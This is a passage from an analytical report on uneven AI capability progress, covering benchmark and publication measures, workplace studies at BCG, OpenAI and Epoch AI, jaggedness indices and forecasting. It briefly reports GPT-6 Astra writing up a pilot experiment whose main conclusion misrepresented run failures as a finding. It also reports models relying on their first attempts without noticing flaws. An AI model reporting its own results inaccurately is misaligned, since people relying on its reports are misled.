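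Huang compares reviewers' scores with a measure of how far later research moved away from the work each paper built on, and finds some evidence that reviewers follow fashion. Reviewers seemed to overrate papers on text-to-video generation and diffusion models (which create images by removing noise), and to underrate papers on quantum machine learning. But the measure may be unreliable for diffusion models, which weakens the evidence for one of the most fashionable topics. It puts an influential, award-winning diffusion paper at only the 26th percentile, because later work stayed close to the paper's own sources.

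Counting published papers also misses much of the research effort. Huang found that 71.2% of the submissions ICLR rejected never reappeared on a preprint server or in another indexed venue. That is about 17,700 papers, or nearly half of all the submissions in the study. The true number may be lower because authors sometimes change a paper's title. Publication maps omit research that companies keep secret, so a company could make a major advance in a subfield while publishing fewer papers.

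Plotting papers and performance together is more informative. If both rise, the subfield's work may be improving performance, though the gains could also come from another subfield. If papers rise and performance stays flat, the problem may be hard or the benchmark may be saturated. Harder tests, unlike more detailed paper counts, would help distinguish these two cases.

### Roadmaps and canaries

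Experts can also map advances that haven't happened yet. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) reviews a 2009 workshop at which 13 specialists tried to agree on a route to human-level AI (HLAI). They placed seven scenarios on a grid whose axes came from Jean Piaget's and Lev Vygotsky's theories of child development. The scenarios included learning video games, understanding stories, learning as a preschool child does, and, at the most advanced end, a general employment test.

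The organisers had wanted a roadmap with milestones in an agreed order, but participants tended to favour routes that matched their own research. The organisers concluded that reaching human-level AI was like climbing a mountain with many possible paths, where nobody could easily tell which was easiest. The workshop therefore produced a list of milestones to watch for, but little guidance on which would come next. By 2019, AI had arguably completed up to half of them.

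Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommend scenario mapping instead. Experts draw a network in which each point is a possible development and each arrow shows that one development helps cause another. Traditional scenario planning usually considers two to eight scenarios, while one form of scenario mapping typically handles 30 to 50. A network can also include several routes to the same goal, so the experts do not have to agree on one.

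In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone use such networks to look for early warnings. They call a milestone a canary, after the birds that warned miners of bad air, if many later advances depend on it. Suppose experts think managing long projects, tutoring a student for years and running a household all require long-term memory, but only running a household requires handling unfamiliar objects. Memory has three arrows leading from it and object handling has one, so a breakthrough in memory would be the more important warning.

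On a capability map, a canary would be a dimension that should improve before several others do, and so give early warning of progress on them. But the arrows represent experts' beliefs about which dimensions require which, and developers may find a way around a supposed requirement, such as keeping notes in a file instead of giving a system memory, in which case the warning would never come. Researchers could test an arrow by checking whether past progress on one dimension preceded progress on the other.

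### When one model serves many subfields

In 2015, the best results in vision and language often came from separate systems. A single general model can now improve results in translation, programming and image understanding on the day it is released. Methods had begun to spread between subfields before such models appeared. Ott and colleagues describe how researchers first applied image-recognition networks to text, then applied transformers, a design from language processing, to images. Li and colleagues found that all five subfields they studied had come to rely more on outside ideas.

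Older categories can also become too broad. In Huang's study, 55 of the 113 topics involve language models, text representations or combinations of vision and language. These topics contain 11,255 papers, or 47% of the papers assigned to a topic. A map with a single axis for all these topics would hide much of what researchers now work on.

Subfields are still useful for describing what AI can do, because a general model can be much better at mathematics than at computer use. They are less useful for explaining why AI improved. If translation gets better because a company trained a stronger general model, counting translation papers does little to explain the improvement.

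General models also change the integration problem that Brundage described. One model can now handle both text and images, but robots still do badly at household tasks, which require perception, planning and movement together. Researchers are working on this combination, and "Vision Language Models for Robotic Control" is one of the clusters that the Observatory expects to grow extremely fast. A map with separate axes for vision, language and robotics would split this work among the three, while a new axis for it would have little history.

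## What AI does unevenly at real work

Benchmarks and publication counts don't measure what happens when people give AI work they would otherwise do themselves. Researchers have studied this by giving AI to randomly chosen workers, analysing what employees delegate to it, and grading its attempts at an employer's own tasks. AI is uneven in all of these studies, though some measure how it changes people's work and others measure what it can finish alone.

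### The consultants' experiment

The best-known experiment dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

Some of the consultants developed a new product and a plan for selling it, a job with 18 parts. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality, according to a summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). The gain in quality was 0.96 standard deviations. If quality followed a bell curve, the average consultant with GPT-4 did better than about 83% of those without it.

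Other consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to combine data from a spreadsheet with evidence from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the correct answer. In the two groups with AI, 60.0% and 70.6% did, which is 19 percentage points lower on average. Consultants who received the overview of prompt-writing also did worse than those without AI.

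This is strong evidence about cause because consultants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, rather than choosing for themselves. But the researchers built the business case to lie outside GPT-4's abilities. The result therefore shows that such tasks existed and that AI could mislead skilled people on them, but not whether they made up 5% or 50% of a consultant's week.

The experiment also measured people using AI, not AI alone. On a map of such effects, zero would mean that AI makes no difference, and the business case would score below zero. A benchmark that tests only the model has no equivalent of a negative score, because a wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it.

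### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has begun to publish figures on coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) in its own research. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) followed a September post that explains the original method.

That method covers whatever people in the research organisation asked agents to do, including requests from people who manage projects or build infrastructure. OpenAI sorts the tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person. It then uses an AI classifier to assess whether the agent succeeded, and leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for November, so the two sets of success rates may not be comparable.

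EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can roughly convert these rates into time horizons by assuming that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the first row and 5.7 hours in the second, the midpoints on a doubling scale. METR's curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October. Both are far below the working week that recent models reach on METR's tasks. Part of the difference may be that METR's human times are for newcomers to a project rather than regular employees. The rest is probably because a researcher's requests are messier than a prepared test.

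Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, which would explain some of the gap.

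*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* describes the second figure in Udinmwen (2026) as agents failing 75% of these coding tasks. This overstates the failure rate, because the 75% includes tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If agents complete 20% of long tasks alone, and more than half of all successes need help, then more than 40% of long tasks succeed in the end.

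Leaving out uncertain outcomes is a more serious problem. If a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks had unclear outcomes and OpenAI excluded them, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The excluded tasks are also unlikely to be typical, because it is much easier to tell whether a broken program now runs than whether a research plan was good. The rates therefore mostly describe tasks whose results are easy to check.

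### Why delegated tasks are a shifting sample

Researchers don't delegate at random. They learn what agents are good at, and what they ask for changes as the agents improve. If $w_c$ is the share of delegated tasks in category $c$ and $s_c$ is the agents' success rate in that category, the overall rate is

$$\sum_c w_c\,s_c$$

and it can rise because the agents improve or because people hand them more of what they already do well. The example below uses OpenAI's two success rates for October and invents everything else.

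| | Share of tasks in monitoring | Success at monitoring | Success at inference code | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| October, if researchers delegate more monitoring | 50% | 79% | 25% | 52% |
| October, if they delegate more inference code | 10% | 79% | 25% | 30% |

Changes in what researchers delegate can make agents' progress look larger or smaller than it is. In both versions of October, the agents improve by 19 points at monitoring and 15 at inference code. In the first version, the overall rate rises by 27 points, of which about 17 come from better agents and 10 from the change in what researchers delegate. In the second, researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work, and the overall rate rises by only 5 points.

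OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have changed what they assign. Success roughly doubled or better in both time bands, so a switch from long tasks to short ones cannot account for the whole rise, but a switch to easier tasks of the same length could. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from a change in task difficulty by running October's agents on a sample of March's tasks, or by picking tasks at random before anyone has judged whether an agent could do them.

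For its September post, OpenAI classified what its agents wrote using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Agents produced more in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. That could be because agents plan badly, because researchers prefer to plan for themselves, or simply because a plan is much shorter than a program. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, so a capability map should leave planning blank rather than rate it low.

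Records of other scientists' use have the same limitation. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. These shares show where scientists find AI worth using, which depends on their habits and needs as well as on what AI can do. How often they follow up is more informative. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. But a scientist may also follow up because an answer was interesting, not because it was poor.

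Anthropic uses a different measure, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The company estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure is a share of the company's research work, weighted by human working time, so work that staff keep for themselves lowers the figure instead of being left out. Its weakness is that the grading relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

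### Epoch AI's test on its own work

When evaluators choose the tasks in advance, users don't decide what to delegate. Epoch AI tried this in February 2026, when its researcher Anson Ho picked tasks from his own job and gave them to the best agents available, which failed all of them.

The organisation repeated the idea on a larger scale in October. As Mantell and Stewart describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

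*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model's work on each task by the percentage of requirements it meets from a list that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reports results for newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two have almost the same ECI score. Two Claude models met the standard Epoch AI would expect of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

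A model that scores 65% may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so a person may have more than 35% of the work left to do. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra wrote up the results, but its main conclusion was wrong because it presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

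The test has only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its true size could easily be 5 points or 30. A second attempt at each task would help show how much of the gap was luck.

Epoch AI's task selection has its own bias, which understates what the models can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Dropping such tasks makes sense in a test meant to find what AI can't yet do, but if testers drop each task as soon as AI masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, however many it has mastered. A fairer record of progress would keep the retired tasks in the average.

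### What each design can establish

| | Random assignment | Source of the tasks | Grading | Who publishes the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants' experiment | Yes, of people to AI or no AI | Researchers wrote them to resemble consulting work | Quality of the product plan, correctness of the business case | Academics and BCG staff |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | No | Requests from researchers in their daily work | AI classifier | The company that makes the agents |
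| Epoch AI's own tasks | No | Realistic versions of the organisation's regular work | People, against a list of requirements | An outside research organisation |

OpenAI's tasks are the most realistic, because somebody needed the result. They are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because they are confidential and OpenAI decides what to publish. Inviting in an evaluator does not fully solve this problem. When METR assessed whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to The Rundown AI's account of the November assessment.

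Epoch AI has less reason to flatter any of the models, and human graders can notice a misleading conclusion or an ugly chart that an automatic test would miss. But their judgement depends on the organisation's taste. Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graphic even with many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, while a staff designer made a simple one. Another employer might have accepted the cluttered graphic.

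Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI used random assignment, so neither can show how much AI changes what people achieve. OpenAI's spending figures can't show this either. The median researcher's agent use cost $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, but the increase could come from more useful work, more expensive models or less efficient agents.

### Weaknesses that recur

More sources report poor judgement on open-ended research than any other weakness. Epoch AI's graders found that models coped well with clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis but struggled to design informative experiments and interpret the results. In November, the models reused existing ideas and had difficulty picking out the key findings. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended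 AI research* reports the same weakness from a separate study, and METR found it when models designed evaluations. The agreement is convincing because the studies used different tasks and judges, but nearly all the judges work in AI research, so it is much weaker evidence about judgement in fields such as law or nursing.

AI systems are also bad at noticing when their own work is inadequate. Models in Epoch AI's November test relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases of updating old scientific software provides similar evidence. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, the agents can repair and speed up the programs, but people then spend much of their time verifying the results. When people don't catch the errors, their work can suffer, as it did for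 the consultants in 2023.

Coding was among the models' strengths at Epoch AI, but inference code was a weak spot at OpenAI. The two organisations probably mean different things by "coding". An interactive chart for a website is a small, self-contained program, whereas inference code has to work with a company's existing systems and run efficiently on many chips. A single "coding" axis would average the two kinds of work and hide the difference in performance.

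The weakness in research judgement may not be permanent either. The OpenAI researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas.

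## How to tell whether progress is uneven

Progress is uneven when AI systems improve at different speeds on different dimensions. A capability profile shows only their levels at one date. AI's research judgement, for example, is at a lower level than its coding, but it could be improving just as fast and still lag because it started lower. Researchers therefore need at least two profiles, from different dates, to tell whether progress is uneven.

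The table shows mathematics and image-reading scores for three invented model families. In this example, ten points represent the same amount of ability everywhere, which real tests don't guarantee.

| Family | First model | Successor | Successor's profile | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (60, 20) | (80, 40) | Uneven | Even |
| B | (40, 40) | (70, 50) | Uneven | Uneven |
| C | (60, 20) | (70, 70) | Even | Uneven |

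Family C closed a 40-point gap, which it could do only by improving faster at image reading. An even profile therefore doesn't show that progress was even. Fixing AI's weak spots also requires uneven progress.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed an index of unevenness in January 2026. It starts from the standardised scores described earlier. If $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the human average and standard deviation, then

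$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The limit $C$, for example 3, clips extreme values, so a model seven standard deviations above the human average counts as 3. Without a limit, one vastly superhuman score would dominate the index, and a task that no person can do could make it infinite. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all $N$ tasks, and $\Delta J$ is its change from one model generation to the next:

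$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}, \qquad \Delta J_t = J_t - J_{t-1}$$

A $J$ of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and the highest possible value is $C$. The worked example uses the two Gemini models:

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
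| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| Clipped scores | | | (1.99, −1.02) | (2.29, 0.47) |
| $J$ | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two clipped scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, $J$ = (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91. $\Delta J$ is about −0.6, so the profile became smoother.

Morris and colleagues present this to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later research. Their caution is justified because the whole gain in mathematics is about one AIME problem.

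Clipping can also hide a large difference between scores. If a model's true scores were 3 and 10, both would count as 3 and $J$ would be 0, the value for a perfectly smooth profile. The paper suggests tying the limit to a human percentile instead, but at the 99th percentile the limit would be 2.3, which Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score has already reached. The paper also suggests using the median absolute deviation, which would reduce the influence of outliers without a fixed limit.

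Saturation has a similar effect. Full marks on both tests would give clipped scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and a $J$ of 0.47. So as models approach full marks, $J$ approaches 0.47, even if their real lead in mathematics is growing.

The result also depends on which people are used as the baseline. For mathematics, they are strong students. Suppose the baseline were average adults instead, and they did so badly on AIME that both Gemini models reached the limit of 3. $J$ would still be lower for Gemini 3 Pro (1.27) than for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.01), but Gemini 3 Pro would look almost as jagged as Gemini 2.5 Pro does in the original example.

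$\Delta J$ is also a poor test of uneven progress. If a model moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2), it improves on only one axis, yet $J$ is 0.5 before and after. The standard deviation of the gains measures unevenness more directly. It is 1 in this example, 0 when every score rises equally, and 0.6 for the Gemini models, whose gains were 0.30 and 1.49.

Unevenness within a single test requires yet another measure. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, emphasises that a model can answer one prompt correctly but give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. An average score hides such failures. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects other kinds of unevenness from earlier studies, such as larger models sometimes doing worse than smaller ones and more reasoning sometimes lowering accuracy. A model can therefore have a different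 profile at each reasoning setting.

### Which gain is bigger?

Suppose a model family's score rises from 50% to 75% on a law test and from 90% to 96% on a coding test. Whether it improved faster at law depends on the unit:

| Unit | Law test | Coding test | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 6 | Law |
| Reduction in errors | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | Coding |
| Log-odds | 1.10 | 0.98 | Nearly equal |

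The log-odds of a score $p$ are $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, the quantity that item response theory relates to ability. Which unit to use depends on the purpose. If every correct answer is worth the same amount of money, percentage points are the natural choice. If a job has ten independent steps that must all be right, the coding gain raises the chance of success from 35% to 66%, while the law gain raises it only from 0.1% to 6%.

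The same problem affects the Gemini example. Measured in human standard deviations, the gain on the visual puzzles was five times the gain in mathematics. But measured by the proportional reduction in errors, progress was even, because the error rate fell by a factor of 2.4 in both mathematics (from 12% to 5%) and the puzzles (from 59% to 25%).

Lewis objected in August 2026 that AI capability has no natural unit. A test score has to reflect what the test is meant to measure, which in turn has to reflect the ability people care about. Loose connections at both steps are enough to rank two models correctly, but comparing the sizes of gains requires almost exact ones, like the connection between a sprinter's 100-metre time and speed. Most abilities have no measure that exact. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability, whereas an AI system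 that made scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts would already be transformative.

How large a step in time horizon looks depends on the scale used. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, the release of Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the rapid growth in hours may come from how human completion times rise with difficulty. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is about 1.3 doublings.

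The mix of tests can also distort the measured speed of progress. Both the ECI and time horizons seem to accelerate in 2024. Lewis suggests that testers had begun giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, which tilted both scales towards what the new models did best. If so, the two measures are not independent evidence of faster progress. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, but a sudden change of speed on one axis is a good reason to check whether the tests changed at the same time.

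The best reply is that some units already measure something people care about. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) makes much the same complaint about ordinary benchmarks but exempts more natural measures, such as time horizons, an agent's profits and how much faster people work with AI. An employer can reasonably say that AI saves more hours each year in programming than in design, without any theory of ability. This reply works for practical questions but not for claims about ability itself, because profits also depend on prices, and hours saved also depend on the people using the system.

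Researchers can also avoid the problem by comparing dates. Lizka points out that comparing lags between models can cancel out a doubtful unit. The same idea works for comparing abilities if researchers record when the best systems pass the same human landmarks on each axis. Suppose the systems pass the average adult in mathematics in January 2023 and the typical specialist in July 2024, 18 months later. In image reading, they pass the average adult in January 2024 and still haven't reached the specialist in December 2026. Stretching either axis wouldn't change those dates. AI would have crossed the human range faster in mathematics, though specialists may be further ahead of other adults in one subject than in the other.

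### Checks on a claim of uneven progress

Several ordinary mistakes can make even progress look uneven, or the reverse:

| Check | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Tests far from saturation | Progress seems to stop on the axis where scores are near the maximum |
| Comparable human baselines | Experts on one axis and average adults on another give the axes different zeros |
| Error bars on the gains | Luck on a few questions looks like a difference in speed |
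| More than one unit | A different scale would reverse the result |
| The same systems and settings throughout | A specialised model or a better harness raises the score on one axis only |

Error bars matter most when a model makes few mistakes. If the coding test has 200 questions, mistakes fell from 20 to 8. Three more mistakes by the newer model would reduce the improvement from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold, and law would then have improved more in every unit. If the law test also has 200 questions, its 19-percentage-point lead in improvement has a standard error of about 5 and is unlikely to be luck. This is solid evidence that law improved more in percentage points, but not that ability improved more in law regardless of the unit.

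Error bars widen as a benchmark saturates. Cotra, who now works at METR, reports a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. That range spans 3.6 doublings, compared with 2.1 for Opus 4.5. With that much uncertainty, nobody could tell whether software had recently moved faster than another domain with a similar growth rate.

Adding benchmarks adds less evidence than it seems to. Lizka estimates that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might amount to three independent pieces of evidence. Many questions within a benchmark may also depend on one skill. FrontierMath's main tiers have 300 problems, so a rise of 20 percentage points could come from broad improvement in mathematics or from a single new technique that solves 60 similar problems.

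The last check is especially important for a frontier envelope. If the mathematics record passes from a general model to a specialised prover while the image record stays with general models, the envelope moves towards mathematics even though no model family has changed direction. Changing the harness can have the same effect, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

A claim that progress is uneven needs a reference point. Epoch AI observes that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once. Uneven progress is usually a departure from this general trend, so researchers should ask whether an ability is falling behind the trend rather than whether it is improving at all.

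### Why mathematics and code advanced first

The leading explanation for uneven progress is that developers can train models most effectively on verifiable tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a program checks each answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. For an essay, developers instead have to estimate quality from people's preferences, which are noisy. If readers pick the better of two essays only 65% of the time, about 15 of their verdicts carry as much information as one verdict that is always right.

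Verifiable rewards can be hard to learn from because successes may be rare. In group relative policy optimization, a method used to train DeepSeek-R1, the model tries each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 8% chance. This kind of training therefore tends to strengthen abilities that a model already partly has, which could widen the gaps in its profile.

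The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a similar explanation after interviewing experts about what AI still couldn't do. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* adds that strategic decisions are hard to learn from because their results take a long time to appear and may have many causes. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction than to coding or mathematics.

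Events since then support this account. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the full report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, describes AI as of September 2025, when people still had an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours. By November 2026, recent models could finish week-long software tasks, most of them verifiable, but METR's staff had still not found any model-designed evaluation useful. Part of this contrast may come from how the work was measured, since being useful to an expert may be a much higher standard than passing a fixed set of tests.

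Verifiability can't fully explain the unevenness, because AI is also weak at some tasks whose answers are easy to check. In Stanford HAI's 2026 report, the best model read analog clocks correctly only about half the time. In OpenAI's figures, agents do worse at writing inference code than at monitoring training runs, even though running the code would reveal many of its faults.

One rival explanation is the supply of training data. Worked mathematics problems are plentiful, but records of how good researchers reject bad ideas are presumably scarce. In pretraining, the initial stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different data at this stage might smooth a model's capability profile. They suspect that later training on verifiable rewards might make it more jagged. They propose measuring jaggedness at several stages of training,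 which would test both ideas.

Developers' priorities are another possible cause. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, notes that AI development has concentrated on code and video, and Claude's unusual strength in software also matches what people believed about Anthropic's aims. The explanations make different predictions about particular cases:

| Observation | Verifiable rewards | Data supply | Developers' priorities |
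|---|---|---|---|
| Research judgement lags | Fits | Fits, if good records are scarce | Fits poorly, since AI companies want help with research |
| Reading analog clocks lags | Fits poorly, since answers are easy to check | Fits, if labelled pictures are scarce | Fits, if few customers need it |
| Claude has been relatively better at software than at mathematics | Fits poorly, since both are verifiable | Possible | Fits |
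| Record on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 100% within eight months | Fits | Fits, if developers made similar games | Fits |

Priorities and verifiability together explain these cases better than either does alone. Developers' priorities determine which weaknesses they try to fix, and verifiability affects how quickly they succeed. If this is right, a neglected but easily checked weakness such as clock reading should disappear soon after developers start working on it, while poor research judgement, which is hard to check, should persist despite heavy investment. A clock-reading score that stayed low after targeted training would be evidence against this explanation.

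*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) formalizes the idea of concentrated effort. It treats training as a fixed budget of changes to a model, divided among directions that matter for different abilities. Shu and Wei prove that if the changes stay concentrated in a few directions, the gains in ability must differ by at least a certain amount. Their theory predicts that early concentration will forecast later jaggedness, and that adding training objectives can revive neglected abilities. The proof assumes the concentration, so it can't show whether data, rewards or commercial aims caused it.

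Morris and colleagues also describe jaggedness as a structural property of current architectures and of how developers scale them. That may be true of jaggedness in general, but individual weaknesses can disappear quickly without any announced change in architecture. Gemini's score on visual puzzles, for example, rose from 41% to 75% in one generation.

### Is the unevenness growing?

The different kinds of evidence agree most about judgement and taste. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced material on 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the next was a childish game about ringing bells, and its readings of the poems ignored what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but hadn't identified any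 of them itself. This matches the weak self-criticism in Epoch AI's tests, though Mollick wonders whether some of the fault lay in the instructions.

Mollick's other experiments make the weakness look narrower than it did a year earlier. AISI had cited a Claude-run vending machine that made no profit as evidence that AI struggled in messy settings. When Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, asked Fable to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments. Its plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had produced it. Mollick ended the experiment before Fable could run the business, so it tested Fable's planning but not its ability to deal with customers for months.

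The sharpest disagreement is between results on prepared tasks and results on companies' own work. Naam finds that 80% time horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work. That gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at four months per doubling. For Google's internal work, the gap is 41-fold. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which would mean faster progress on benchmarks than on real work. But the benchmark horizons are extrapolated, and the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate change over time, so the size of the gap is better evidence than its growth.

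Studies also differ on whether abilities are improving at different speeds. METR's time horizons doubled every few months in software and about every 20 months in driving, while ADeLe's records rose steadily in all ten groups of abilities. The two results are compatible, because the ADeLe tests were text-only and couldn't have found slow progress in driving. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, in turn, criticises time horizons for reducing every aspect of difficulty to a single measure. The falling correlations between benchmarks could reflect growing specialisation or saturation.

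Even when both profiles are complete, whether the newer one is more uneven can depend on whether the spread is measured in points or as a share of the average score. Across the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 2.7 points for GPT-4 to 3.1 for GPT-5, but fell from 99% to 55% of the average score. Four of GPT-4's scores were at the minimum and two of GPT-5's were at the maximum, so the scores don't show any differences beyond those limits.

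For some pairs of abilities, it is clearer whether the gap is narrowing or widening. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between mathematics and visual puzzles narrowed from about 3.0 to 1.8 human standard deviations. Computer use has nearly reached the human baseline on its main benchmark. Driving fell further behind software in METR's 2025 data on Tesla.

There is good evidence that AI models are weaker at judgement, but hardly any measurement of how fast they are improving at it. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR's two verbal grades for designing evaluations show some improvement, but not whether it is slower than in coding. AISI suggests looking for wins in competitions that people judge, such as essay prizes. Entering successive models in the same competition, with judges who didn't know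 which entries came from AI, would begin to show how the models' judgement changes over time.

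## What a many-dimensional picture changes in forecasts and comparisons

Uneven progress matters to forecasters whenever a milestone requires more than one ability. Suppose AI has a time horizon of 40 hours in ability A, doubling every 4 months, and 10 hours in ability B, doubling every 12 months. The milestone is a project that requires 160 hours, about a working month, in both. An ability with a horizon of $h$ that doubles every $d$ months reaches a target $M$ after

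$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{M}{h}$$

months. The table adds an index that averages the logarithms of the two horizons.

| | Horizon now | Doubling time | Reaches 160 hours after | Horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | 40 hours | 4 months | 8 months | 905 hours |
| Ability B | 10 hours | 12 months | 48 months | 28 hours |
| Index | 20 hours | 6 months | 18 months | 160 hours |

A doubles every 4 months and B every 12 months, so the index, which averages their growth rates, doubles every 6 months. The index reaches 160 hours after 18 months, but B has then reached only 28 hours and needs another 30 months to reach the 160 hours the project requires.

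Better data on A would not improve this forecast. The milestone would still take 48 months if A doubled every 3 months instead of 4, but it would come a year earlier if B doubled every 9 months instead of 12. Forecasters therefore gain most by measuring the slowest-growing ability. In AI research that may well be judgement, and hardly anyone has measured how fast it grows.

### Bottlenecks and ways around them

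The weakest ability sets the date only if the project needs both abilities and nothing can replace either. If one ability is enough, the date depends on which one reaches the required level first. For example, an attacker can break into a company either by finding a software flaw or by deceiving an employee, so with the figures above the danger arrives after 8 months.

People can also do the part that AI can't, so after 8 months AI could take over the A work while people continued with B. If B makes up a quarter of the work and people do it no faster than before, the project can go at most four times as fast, however good AI becomes at A. A tool that doubled B's horizon would bring the milestone forward by 12 months, but one that doubled A's would not bring it forward at all.

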